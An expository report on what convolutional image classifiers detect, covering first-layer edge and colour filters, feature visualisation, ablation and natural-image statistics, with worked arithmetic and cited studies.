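# What convolutional image classifiers detect: edges, light and shade, and the parts people name

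## What is a convolutional network, and how can one tell what its units respond to?

A convolutional neural network is a computer program that turns an image into a list of scores, one for each category it can assign. It works in layers, and each layer computes new numbers from small neighbourhoods of the layer before. These networks became the standard tool for labelling photographs after 2012. A different design, the transformer, has since taken over much of that work, but researchers have examined the insides of convolutional classifiers in unusual detail.

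The designers of a convolutional network fix its layout, and training sets the numbers it computes with. Nobody tells the network what an edge, a shadow or a dog's ear looks like, so people have to study it after training to find out what it detects. A common summary is that these networks detect edges, shadows and arrangements of light, and not the parts a person would name. Whether that is right depends partly on the layer and partly on what counts as evidence that a piece of a network "detects" something.

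### From a photograph to class scores

A digital colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for its amounts of red, green and blue, usually on a scale from 0 to 255. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the network's entire input is 150,528 numbers. Outlines, objects and the position of the sun are not recorded separately.

The first layer applies filters to the image. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3 or 7 by 7. In a process called convolution, the program lays the filter over a patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, and adds up the products, usually with a constant. It then moves the filter along and repeats this until it has covered the image. Next, the rectified linear unit (ReLU) sets negative results to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

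A filter might have three identical rows, (−1, 0, 1). If we ignore colour and the constant, each row gives −10 + 0 + 200 = 190 over a patch that is dark on the left (10) and light on the right (200), so the three rows together give 570.

| Each row of the patch | Sum of the nine products | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 200 | 570 | 570 |
| 200, 10, 10 | −570 | 0 |
| 120, 120, 120 | 0 | 0 |

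An evenly lit patch gives zero however bright it is, because the weights add up to zero. The mirrored edge gives a negative sum, which the ReLU sets to zero, so detecting light-to-dark edges takes another filter with the signs reversed. One also can't tell from the 570 what made the edge, because a black dog against snow and the border of a shadow on a pale wall can put the same nine numbers under the filter.

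A unit (many papers write "neuron" or "channel") is one filter together with its output at all positions, and its activation is the number it gives at one position for one image. Units in the second layer work the same way on the activations of the first. Activity in an earlier unit at a given spot raises the later unit's sum if the weight for that spot is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. A unit that adds the activations for a vertical edge and a horizontal edge meeting at their ends is a crude corner detector.

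Between some layers, the network also pools. It divides each unit's output into small blocks, such as 2 by 2, and keeps only the largest value in each. This preserves information about whether a pattern occurred but discards some of the detail about where. Stacking layers and pooling both widen the receptive field, the region of the input image that can affect a unit's activation at one position. With 3 by 3 filters moved one pixel at a time and no pooling, the receptive field is 3 pixels across in the first layer, 5 in the second and 7 in the third. Pooling makes it grow faster. A unit whose receptive field is 7 pixels across in a 224-pixel-wide photograph cannot respond to a dog's ear as a whole unless the dog appears very small.

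Finally, the network computes a weighted sum of the last activations for each class. These sums are the class scores, or logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total of the results.

### What training supplies

Most of the networks whose units researchers have examined were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs from the web. Its usual version has about 1.28 million training images, each labeled with one of 1,000 classes, more than 100 of which are dog breeds.

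Training starts from random weights. The program runs a batch of photographs through the network and measures the error, normally as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It then calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. Repeating this many thousands of times is called gradient descent. The only guidance is each photograph's label, such as "Samoyed", which doesn't indicate which pixels are ear, which are snow, or that ears exist. The network can therefore learn to detect any intermediate pattern that helps separate the classes, whether it is a kind of edge, an ear, or the grass that tends to lie under dogs.

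Four networks appear often in this research. AlexNet, with eight layers of learned weights, won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin and made the approach standard. VGG (2014) stacks small 3 by 3 filters up to 19 layers deep. InceptionV1 (2014), also known as GoogLeNet, runs filters of several sizes side by side. ResNet (2015) adds shortcuts that carry a block's input past the block, which made it practical to train networks with 50 or more layers.

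InceptionV1 is the convolutional network whose units people have catalogued most closely. Its layers are, in order, conv2d0 to conv2d2, mixed3a and mixed3b, mixed4a to mixed4e, and mixed5a and mixed5b. This report calls the three conv2d layers early and mixed3a to mixed4e middle, although the researchers who did most of the cataloguing also count mixed3a and mixed3b as early vision.

### Two claims in one

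The statement that a classifier detects light and not parts combines two claims. The first, that its units respond to patterns of light, is true of every unit in every layer because the input contains nothing else. It would be true even of a unit that responded to all dogs' ears and only to them. The second, that no units track the parts people name, could be false, and showing that the first layer responds to edges does not establish it.

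Researchers have disagreed for years about whether networks detect the parts people name. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports edge and curve detectors in InceptionV1's early layers and detectors for floppy ears and wheels in later ones. It also describes the views of sceptics, who argue that networks rely mainly on texture, local structure or patterns too faint for people to see, and that units that look meaningful are misread or unimportant. The paper suggests that some of the dispute arises because researchers lack words to distinguish an object detector from a texture detector whose texture tends to appear with the object.

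The images that activate a unit can fit several descriptions of what it detects. Photographs of dog heads, for example, strongly activate unit 409 in mixed4b. Olah asks in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* how we know that this unit isn't a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads.

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) sets out three conditions for saying that a unit detects curves. The curve itself should cause the activation, rather than something that tends to appear with curves (causality). The unit should respond to curves of many sizes and colours (generality), and it should not respond to anything unrelated (purity). The available methods differ considerably in which of these conditions they can test.

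### Photographs and optimised images

The simplest method is to run a large set of photographs through the network and look at those that activate the unit most. This doesn't show what in the photographs causes the activation. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a unit whose top images all show a cat and a basketball. The unit may be responding to the cat, the ball or both. Cammarata and colleagues encountered this problem with unit 379 of mixed3b, which has many clocks among its top images. They traced which units in the preceding layer had increased the activation and showed that the clock's curved rim caused it.

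Top images are also a tiny and unrepresentative sample of what a unit does. Unit 379 activates positively in only 11% of cases, and most of those activations are weak. Cammarata labelled more than 800 images by hand, drawn from every level of activation, without seeing the activations. The images with the strongest activations reliably contained curves, while many with weak activations seemed to contain none. Weighting each case by the size of its activation, the group found that clear and imperfect curves account for 55% of the unit's output. They attribute the rest to noise and to subtle curves that the labelling missed. This is plausible, but it leaves purity less firmly established than causality.

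These problems persist in newer work. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers through sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned items. It reports pairs of items that respond to nearly the same images and regions but stand for different properties, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) argues that when researchers keep every image that activates a unit above some cut-off, the examples tend to cluster just above it. A slight change in the cut-off can then replace many of them and alter what the unit seems to mean. The evidence is a proof and a small simulation, so it is less clear how often this misleads anyone in practice.

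Feature visualisation replaces the search through photographs with a calculation. In the notation of *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), slightly simplified, the aim is to find

x* = arg max f(x),

where x is an image and f(x) the activation of the chosen unit. The program starts from random noise, holds the network's weights fixed and repeatedly changes the image by

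x ← x + η ∂f/∂x,

with η a small step size. It is the arithmetic of training with the pixels in place of the weights, and it climbs where training descends. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list the options for f: a unit at one position, a unit across all positions, or a class score before softmax. They avoid the class probability, since an image can raise that simply by making the other classes less likely.

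The advantage of this method is that everything in the finished image is there because it raised the unit's activation, so a basketball that merely appears alongside the cat should drop out. For unit 409, the optimised image shows a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as a head, which is evidence against the idea that the unit responds only to snouts.

Optimising an image without constraints mostly produces fine-grained noise that the network responds to strongly but in which people see nothing recognisable. To get a legible picture, one can penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, shift and rotate the image a little at each step, or keep it close to a learned model of real photographs. Stronger constraints make the picture look more natural, but they also make it harder to tell which of its contents came from the unit.

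A single optimised image can also show only part of what a unit responds to. In one such image, unit 143 of mixed4a looked like a detector for the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimised several images to differ from one another, some had no eyes, and they concluded that the unit responds mostly to fur texture rather than to that part of the head. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon similar in texture and colour to dog fur. Unit 55 of mixed4e responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, which no single image shows well. Cadena (2018) concludes in *Diverse feature visualizations* that the strongest stimulus gives a very incomplete account of a unit, and that one also needs to know which changes to the stimulus don't affect the unit's response.

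### How much do the pictures tell people?

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) compared the two kinds of picture in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for one unit of InceptionV1, some that activated it strongly and some that activated it least. These were either photographs or feature visualisations made by the 2017 method. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit strongly, so guessing would score 50%. In the first experiment, with 10 people, accuracy was 82% with visualisations and 92% with photographs, and correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In the second, with 23 people, accuracy was 72% with visualisations and 91% with photographs. With a single strongly activating image for reference, accuracy fell to 64% and 73%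 respectively. People who knew convolutional networks did no better than those who did not, and units hand-picked for being interpretable were not significantly easier than random ones.

Visualisations therefore carry information, but ordinary photographs carry more. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that the design favours high scores, because the test photographs came from the opposite extremes of each unit's range. The 92% score is also a poor measure of understanding because the reference and test photographs came from the same collection. Participants could therefore do just as well by looking for something that often appears alongside whatever activates the unit. Someone who mistook unit 379 for a clock detector would still choose correctly whenever the right answer contained a clock.

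Participants did better when they could also see images that did not activate the unit. Gu and colleagues found the same in 2026 when an AI model, GPT-5.6-Terra, judged features of a transformer called DINOv3. On bird photographs, GPT-5.6-Terra picked the more activating of two images 66.3% of the time when it saw only the images that most activated a feature, and 73.0% of the time when it also saw images with low activation. Published galleries of units often leave out images with low activation.

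Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raise a more basic objection to feature visualisation in *Don't trust your eyes*. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from optimised images and switches the units' behaviour accordingly. The last-layer units responded to photographs as before, but optimising an image to activate them produced whatever picture the researchers had chosen, including the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, a different manipulation made all 512 units of one layer yield nearly the same visualisation without changing accuracy.

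That takes deliberate tampering, which matters more to auditors than to someone studying a network that no one has altered. The next experiment used an unmodified InceptionV1. If the optimised image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. But through the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for optimised images differed from those for photographs of the same class about as much as the activations for photographs of another class did. They became more similar only in the last third. These images were optimised for the final class units. An image optimised for a unit two or three layers from the pixels has far fewer unnatural ways to activate that unit, so the result casts more doubt on pictures meant to show a whole class, such as dogs, than on pictures of what edge and curve units detect.

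Geirhos and colleagues also prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two images that produce a unit's highest and lowest responses can guarantee a correct prediction of even whether its response to a new image will be nearer the highest or the lowest. The theorem covers worst cases and doesn't establish how trained units usually behave. They recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses and confirming them by other means.

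Researchers have kept trying to improve optimised images. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) fed optimised class images back into the ResNet-50 used to make them. The network assigned the intended class to 21% of the images made by the 2017 method and 29% of those made by MACO, a later method that fixes the mix of coarse and fine detail to that of a typical photograph. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) had reported better scores for MACO than for its predecessor, but warned that no single score is enough. VITAL's own method adjusts an image until its activations in several layers are distributed like those of real reference photographs, rather than maximising an activation. ResNet-50 assigned the intended class to 99.9% of the resulting class images, and 58 participants found them much easier to interpret. However, the method also reproduces whatever tends to occur together in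 the reference photographs. Görgün and colleagues try to filter this out by weighting each activation by its relevance to the target unit, so that the image for an animal-face unit does not include surrounding grass.

### Drawn patterns, weights and ablation

An experimenter can test whether a unit detects curves by drawing curves and measuring its response. Cammarata and colleagues did this for units in layer mixed3b, using curves of every orientation and a range of radii. The best drawings raised the curve units' responses to as much as 24 standard deviations above their average over ImageNet, and changes of colour and brightness made little difference. These results are the strongest evidence that the units respond to curves in general. A plot of response against one property, such as orientation, is called a tuning curve and is a standard tool in the study of animal vision. *High-Low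 Frequency Detectors* applies it to units that prefer fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other.

The same plots showed that barely visible changes in a curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so the units are more brittle than the word "detector" suggests. Drawn patterns can show that curves are enough to activate a unit, and perhaps that angles activate it less, but they can't reveal a second trigger that nobody thought to draw. Drawing a dog's head is also laborious, since it requires a three-dimensional model seen from many sides.

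Reading the weights requires no test images. This is easy in the first layer, where the weights multiply pixel colours and can be displayed as a small picture. In deeper layers, one can't interpret a weight of 0.3 without knowing what the earlier unit it connects to responds to. That is why the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) can call a trained network a black box even though every number in it can be inspected. When one understands the earlier units, the weights can be quite easy to read. Olah and colleagues show a 5 by 5 grid of weights joining an early curve unit to a later one of the same orientation, with the strong positive weights lying along the arc of the curve. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the same group set the weights of an artificial network by hand, following their account of the learned algorithm. The resulting units respond to drawn curves much as the learned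 ones do, which would have been unlikely if the account were wrong.

The method is hard to apply to units that respond to several unrelated things. If two such units have five meanings each, the connection between them could represent 25 possible relations. The method is also slow. Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 units quite well, including about 80% of those in early vision. The units they understood less well are therefore mostly in the later layers, where detectors for named parts would be.

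Ablation tests what a unit contributes by setting its output to zero and seeing what the network then gets wrong. When Olah's team removed a unit that responds to right-facing animal heads and necks, the network began to misclassify animals facing right. A picture of the unit could not have shown that the classifier used it. But as Gu and colleagues point out, a changed prediction does not identify which property the unit contributed. To find that property, they alter a feature, turn the altered activations back into an image and look at what has changed. Adding such images to the high and low examples raised the AI judge's accuracy on bird photographs from 73.0% to 74.8%, but lowered it on ImageNet from 76.9% to 76.2%. A prediction that stays the same after an ablation is even harder to interpret, because other units may carry the same information.

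## What do the first layers respond to?

The first-layer filters of most vision networks are mainly of two kinds. When displayed as pictures, Gabor filters show stripes that fade away from the centre, and colour-contrast detectors show one colour changing to a nearly opposite one, such as blue to yellow. Both kinds seem to arise largely from regularities in photographs.

### Stripes and colours

Bertoni, Montobbio and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of Lie symmetries in functional architectures learned by CNNs*, write the basic Gabor filter as

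ψ(x, y) = A e^(−(x² + y²)/2) cos(2πfx + φ),

where x and y are distances from the filter's centre. The cosine makes the stripes, f sets how closely they are packed, and the exponential makes them fade. A is the overall strength. Shifting, rotating and stretching this pattern gives the rest of the family.

The phase φ determines where the stripes fall. At φ = 0 the filter has a positive bar in the middle and negative bars beside it, so it responds well to a thin light line. At φ = −90° the filter is negative on the left and positive on the right, so it responds to a step from dark to light. If f is 1/4 and A is 1, the three central weights of this second filter are (−0.61, 0, 0.61), which is the edge filter (−1, 0, 1) multiplied by 0.61.

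Bertoni and colleagues trained a small network on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and fitted the formula to its 64 oriented filters. For the 48 that fitted best, the correlation between filter and formula averaged about 93%. Some of the others had more complicated shapes. The network had a single extra filter before these 64, to imitate the pathway from the eye to the brain. Without it, some of the filters were blobs with no orientation instead of stripes.

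How far a filter depends on colour is also measurable. At each pixel it has three weights, for red, green and blue, which one can treat as an arrow in three dimensions. *A Kernel-Aware Regularization Model for Chromatic-Robust Detection* splits this arrow into a part along (1, 1, 1), which responds to brightness, and a remainder, which responds to colour. Adding up the squared lengths of each part over the whole filter gives E_L for brightness and E_C for colour, and the score is

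E_C / (E_L + E_C).

A filter with weights (1, 1, 1) scores 0, and one with weights (1, −0.5, −0.5) scores 1. A filter that uses only the red channel, with weights (1, 0, 0), scores 2/3, because a change in red alters both the colour and the brightness.

Some first-layer filters respond mainly to colour and others mainly to orientation. *An analysis of information segregation in parallel streams* describes a version of AlexNet with two separate streams. One first-layer filter responded most strongly to red and had almost no preferred orientation (colour index 0.994, orientation index 0.03), while a filter in the other stream had a colour index of 0.001 and an orientation index of 0.77. Many filters in ordinary networks are more mixed. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) report an average correlation of 0.55 between the red, green and blue weights of the first-layer filters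 in a standard ResNet-34. The correlation would be 1 if every filter treated the three colours alike.

Networks trained from different random starting weights tend to learn the same filters. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four such networks based on AlexNet and paired units whose activations rose and fell together over the same photographs. On average, the units matched most closely in the first layer. The best pairs there had correlations near 1, but for some units the best match was only about 0.3. So the networks learn a similar mix of filters overall, though a particular filter may appear in one network and not in another.

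Not every network learns both Gabor filters and patches of opposed colours. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) reports that the first layers of its CIFAR-10 networks contained the colour patches but no clear Gabor filters. After ordinary training, the filters were hardly more stripe-like than random starting weights. Bertoni and colleagues did get Gabor filters from CIFAR-10, perhaps partly because they had removed the colour from the images.

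Most units in conv2d0, InceptionV1's first layer, are of the two usual kinds, but they are messier than those in other networks. The researchers who catalogued them suspect that the training signal reached this layer too weakly. Gradient descent calculates the first layer's corrections by working backwards through all the later layers, and the corrections can shrink on the way. InceptionV1 predates the general use of batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, and of Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Both make deep networks easier to train.

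The researchers say they have no way of knowing whether this explanation is right. It probably doesn't explain every noisy filter, because Kihara and colleagues describe ResNet-34's first-layer filters as noisy even though the network has batch normalisation and shortcuts. However, they were comparing those filters with unusually smooth ones.

### Why Gabor filters come in opposite pairs

Gabor filters almost always have a partner with nearly the same weights but opposite signs. Shang, Sohn and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units*, looked for such partners in AlexNet by finding, for each filter, the one with the lowest cosine similarity. This measure is 1 for identical patterns, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. In the first layer, the lowest similarities were far more negative than those among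 random filters. The difference shrank in deeper layers.

Shang and colleagues attribute the pairs to the ReLU, which outputs zero whenever a filter's weighted sum x is negative. A filter followed by a ReLU therefore doesn't respond to edges of the opposite direction. The network needs a second filter to detect those, the same one with its signs reversed, which gives ReLU(−x).

They tested this by building a network in which each filter in the first four layers passes on both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x). After training on ImageNet, the filters no longer formed opposite pairs, and the lowest similarities matched those of random filters. The explanation predicts this result, although the comparison is not perfectly controlled because the network's design differed somewhat from AlexNet's.

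The partner also responds at positions where the first filter's output is zero. The row (−1, 2, −1) is a crude version of the Gabor filter with a bar in the middle. Suppose it slides along the pixels 10, 10, 200, 200. Over the first three it gives −10 + 20 − 200 = −190, which the ReLU turns into zero, and over the last three it gives −10 + 400 − 200 = 190. The row with its signs reversed, (1, −2, 1), gives 190 over the first three pixels, so it detects the edge at the position the first row misses.

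The next layer of InceptionV1, conv2d1, can combine the two. Its filters are 1 by 1, so each unit has a single weight for each unit in conv2d0. If it gives both members of a pair a weight of 1, the result is

ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

One of the two terms is always zero, and the other is the absolute value of x. For the dark-to-light patch that gave x = 570, the sum is 570 + 0. For its mirror image, where x = −570, it is 0 + 570. The new unit's response therefore doesn't depend on which side is dark.

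Researchers who studied InceptionV1 call these units complex Gabor detectors, after the complex cells in the visual cortex. The learned versions are less exact than the formula. They combine several Gabor filters with similar orientations, which also makes them tolerate small changes in an edge's position and angle. Other units in the layer include colour-contrast detectors that tolerate more variation than those in conv2d0.

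Adding the pair discards the direction of the edge, but subtracting one from the other recovers it, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) uses this identity to show that the two halves together preserve the whole signal. Later units can therefore either use the direction or ignore it. In a network that passes on both halves, Shang and colleagues compared the weights that the next layer gives to each. The correlation averaged only 0.37 in the first layer, but would be 1 if the next layer always weighted the two halves alike.

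They also trained versions that pass on only |x|, so that no later layer can learn which side was dark.

| What the units pass on | ImageNet error, first four layers changed | ImageNet error, first nine layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) only (unchanged network) | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| The absolute value, \|x\| | 41.1% | 43.3% |
| Both ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) | 39.8% | 40.2% |

The network doesn't need the direction of contrast in its early layers, but discarding it in deeper layers lowers accuracy. The networks that kept both halves did best, though they also had more weights to train.

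### Is this edge detection?

People can see an edge wherever two regions differ, whichever side is lighter and whatever their colours. Le and Kayal (2020), in *Revisiting Edge Detection in Convolutional Neural Networks*, argue that no single first-layer unit can detect edges in this general sense.

Suppose each colour runs from 0 to 1, and let Δ_R, Δ_G and Δ_B be the differences in average red, green and blue between the right and left halves of a patch. A unit that compares the halves computes

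x = w_R Δ_R + w_G Δ_G + w_B Δ_B.

If the left half is turquoise (0.1, 0.7, 0.7) and the right half is red (0.9, 0.3, 0.3), the differences are +0.8, −0.4 and −0.4. With equal weights on the three colours, these sum to zero, so the unit responds as it would to a patch of uniform colour, even though a person with normal colour vision would easily see the border. A unit with different weights would detect this border but miss another, because for any choice of weights some combination of differences cancels out.

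Swapping the two halves reverses the edge's direction and changes x to −x. For a unit to detect the edge in both directions, x and −x must both exceed its threshold, so the threshold must be below zero. But a blank patch gives x = 0, so the unit would wrongly detect an edge there too.

The table compares an ordinary unit, an opposite pair and the edge unit that Le and Kayal propose, with all weights set to 1.

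| Differences in red, green and blue | One unit, after the ReLU | Opposite pair, added | Le and Kayal's edge unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6, +0.6, +0.6 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| +0.8, −0.4, −0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The opposite pair solves the problem of direction but not that of colour. The edge unit takes the absolute value for each colour separately and only then adds them:

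o = Σ α_c |w · (p_c − p̄_c)| + b.

Here p_c is the patch in colour c, p̄_c is its average, w is a pattern of weights that all three colours share, α_c is a positive weight for each colour, and b is a constant. An ordinary network could compute the same thing with two layers, using a pair of opposite first-layer units for each colour and a second-layer unit that adds all six activations.

Le and Kayal checked the argument by training tiny networks on patches of 5 by 5 pixels to tell diagonal edges in random colours from random noise. After 1,000 updates, a single unit was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Adding a layer with one filter before the output raised accuracy to 92%, and using three filters raised it to 99.9%.

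A network that can learn to detect edges in general won't necessarily do so when its task is to label photographs, so Le and Kayal tested the units of a trained VGG-16. For each of eight orientations, they generated 10,000 edges in random colours and 10,000 noise patches, then chose the activation threshold for each unit that best separated edges from noise. The table shows the accuracy of the best unit in each layer across the eight orientations.

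| VGG-16 layer | Receptive field, in pixels | Accuracy of the best unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| 3 | 9 × 9 | 0.87 to 0.98 |
| 4 | 11 × 11 | 0.82 to 0.97 |
| 5 | 15 × 15 | 0.81 to 0.93 |

Guessing would give 0.50. These figures are upper limits, because Le and Kayal chose the thresholds using the test patches. It is also unclear which photographs the network was trained on, since the paper's text describes a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, but the caption of the results table lists CIFAR-10.

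The first-layer units may respond to edges despite their low scores, because random noise is a difficult comparison for a filter only 3 pixels wide. Le and Kayal calculate that chance differences between the two halves of a 5 by 5 patch have a standard deviation of about 0.12. The same calculation gives about 0.24 for two columns of three pixels, so noise at that scale quite often resembles an edge. The first-layer filters of AlexNet and InceptionV1 might do better because they are 11 and 7 pixels wide. The test edges also had random colours. In photographs, red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together, so cancellations like the one between turquoise and red should be less common.

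Le and Kayal replaced the first layer of two networks with their own edge units to see what general edge detection would change. They tested the networks on negative images, in which light becomes dark and each colour becomes its opposite.

| Network and images | First layer | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy, negatives | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 82.8% | 32.7% | 60.5% |
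| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Edge units | 77.5% | 76.3% | 1.6% |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | Ordinary | 52.4% | 11.6% | 77.9% |
| ResNet, Tiny ImageNet | Edge units | 44.1% | 42.5% | 3.7% |

Networks with edge units lose little accuracy on negatives largely because of the units' design. Turning an image into its negative reverses the sign of every difference, and the absolute value removes the sign. The ordinary networks' large losses are more informative, because they show that these networks depend on the direction or colour of contrasts as well as their location. Negatives reverse both direction and colour, so they can't separate the two effects. When Le and Kayal shifted the colours instead, the ordinary networks lost 25.8% and 41.0% of their accuracy, and those with edge units lost 5.6% and 23.9%.

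Edge units lowered accuracy on normal images by about 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on Tiny ImageNet. Colour evidently helps to tell classes apart, whether or not it is part of what people mean by the class. Le and Kayal also noticed that the ordinary first layer contained opposite pairs of colour edges, such as orange above blue and blue above orange, while the layer of edge units had only one copy of each shape. This fits Shang and colleagues' explanation of the pairs.

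In 2026, Kihara and colleagues found a similar dependence on colour. Their standard ResNet-34 labelled 73.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly in colour and 62.4% in greyscale, although greyscale keeps nearly all the outlines a person would use. Rotating a photograph's hues substantially changed the responses of many units in the earliest layers.

They also trained a ResNet-34 on colour photographs to imitate the outputs of a network trained on recordings from event cameras, which register only changes in brightness. This version's early responses barely changed with hue, and its accuracy fell only from 53.5% in colour to 52.6% in greyscale. Early layers can therefore be nearly independent of colour. The network it imitated classified only 48% of its own images correctly, so the ResNet-34's low accuracy in colour is not a fair measure of how much accuracy is lost when early layers ignore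 colour.

Sensitivity to colour also continues beyond the first layers. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) classed about 30% of the units in the second convolutional layer as colour-selective, and around 20% in deeper layers.

Many first-layer units can fairly be called edge detectors only in a narrow sense. Each responds to a change in light or colour with a particular orientation, direction and mix of colours, whatever caused the change.

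### Which images an early layer groups together

Another approach is to compare all the activations in a layer at once to see which photographs produce similar ones. Mahaut and Baroni (2026) did this for four networks in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*. ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and ViT, a transformer, had learned to classify labelled images. DINOv2 and iGPT, also transformers, had learned without labels, DINOv2 by self-supervised distillation and iGPT by predicting the next pixel.

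One example compares each network's activations for a photograph of a sporting dog with its activations for 100,000 other images. In early layers, the images with the most similar activations share a green, natural background, often a lawn. In middle layers, they show four-legged animals, many of them dogs and often in the same position as the original. In the late layers of every network except iGPT, they are all dogs, often of the same breed.

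To measure this more generally, Mahaut and Baroni scored 2,000 photographs on three properties. Edge density is the share of pixels that a standard edge-finding program marks as edges. Colour warmth compares the amounts of red and blue, and texture complexity is the variability of the brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. For each property they took the 100 highest, 100 middle and 100 lowest photographs, which gave nine groups. They measured the share of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours that belonged to at least one of the same groups. If the layer arranged images at random, that share would be 15.2%.

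In the early layers of all four networks it was above 48%. Colour warmth mattered in every network, especially in iGPT. This agrees with the filters in the first layer but is weaker evidence about what the layer computes. Warm and cool photographs already differ in their pixels, so a layer that only passed the pixels on would probably group them by warmth too.

The networks diverged in the later layers. In ViT and ConvNeXt, the two trained with labels, the share of neighbours in the same group fell considerably towards the final layers. In DINOv2 it stayed close to its starting level, while the network also increasingly grouped images by what they show. In iGPT it rose to 51% in the middle layers and then declined slightly. Mahaut and Baroni suggest that a classifier no longer needs edge density or warmth once it has information about the class, whereas the other training tasks still reward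 keeping such details. That is plausible, but DINOv2 also has more than three times as many weights as either classifier, and its size may help it keep both kinds of information.

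## Why do edge filters appear without anyone asking for them?

Edge filters appear partly because of how pixel values vary in photographs. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, because most of a photograph shows surfaces that change gradually, such as sky, snow or a dog's flank. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, found that even pixels ten positions apart have a correlation above 0.5. Abrupt changes, which people see as edges and lines, are rarer.

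Similar neighbours make the pixel values redundant, since one pixel largely predicts the next. Suppose two neighbouring pixels a and b, measured from their average brightness, each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Their sum then has a variance of 1 + 1 + 1.8 = 3.8, and their difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 1.8 = 0.2. Whitening removes the redundancy by rescaling such components until all vary equally and none are correlated. Here one divides each by the square root of its variance:

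s = (a + b) / 1.95 and d = (a − b) / 0.45.

Whitening therefore amplifies the difference between two neighbouring pixels about four times as much as their sum. That difference is the simplest edge filter, so removing redundancy already gives edges more weight.

### What correlations miss

Whitening depends only on the relations between pairs of pixels, which miss most of the structure of an edge. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, demonstrated this with a picture of squiggly lines. They made a new image that matched the original in the statistics of every pair of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, but the lines were lost. A second image, which matched the joint statistics of 3 by 3 blocks, reproduced the lines' local structure. They concluded that describing a line or an edge takes the joint statistics of at least three pixels.

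Any image is also a sum of waves of different widths, each with an amplitude and a phase, which sets where its crests fall. Loxley (2013) explains in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics* that the amplitudes contain all the information about correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases contain the rest. A sharp edge occurs where waves of many widths line up, so shuffling the phases destroys the edge but leaves those correlations unchanged.

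Principal component analysis uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels. It finds patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated from patch to patch and ranks them by how much of the variation they account for. In the two-pixel example, the principal components are the sum and the difference. In photographs, the strongest components are coarse and the weakest are fine, and each extends across the whole patch instead of fading out from a centre as a Gabor filter does.

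A few of the strongest components do look like edge filters. But in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, also from 1996, Olshausen and Field point out that images with the same amplitudes as photographs but random phases give components that look identical. Those images are cloudy noise without edges, so edges can't explain the resemblance.

### Sparse and independent components

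Olshausen and Field suspected that photographs have a sparse structure, meaning that a few items from a large set are enough to describe any one of them. They modelled a patch as a weighted sum of patterns,

I(x, y) = Σ a_i φ_i(x, y),

where the patterns φ_i are the same for all patches and the amounts a_i differ from patch to patch. Their program looked for the patterns and amounts that minimise

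E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ a_i φ_i(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(a_i / σ).

The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second is a penalty for using many patterns at once; λ sets its weight and σ sets its scale. One choice for S is log(1 + x²). If σ is 1, two patterns at strength 1 give a total penalty of 2 log 2 = 1.39 before weighting by λ. One pattern at strength 1.41 gives log 3 = 1.10, although the sum of squares is the same. Two other choices for S gave similar results.

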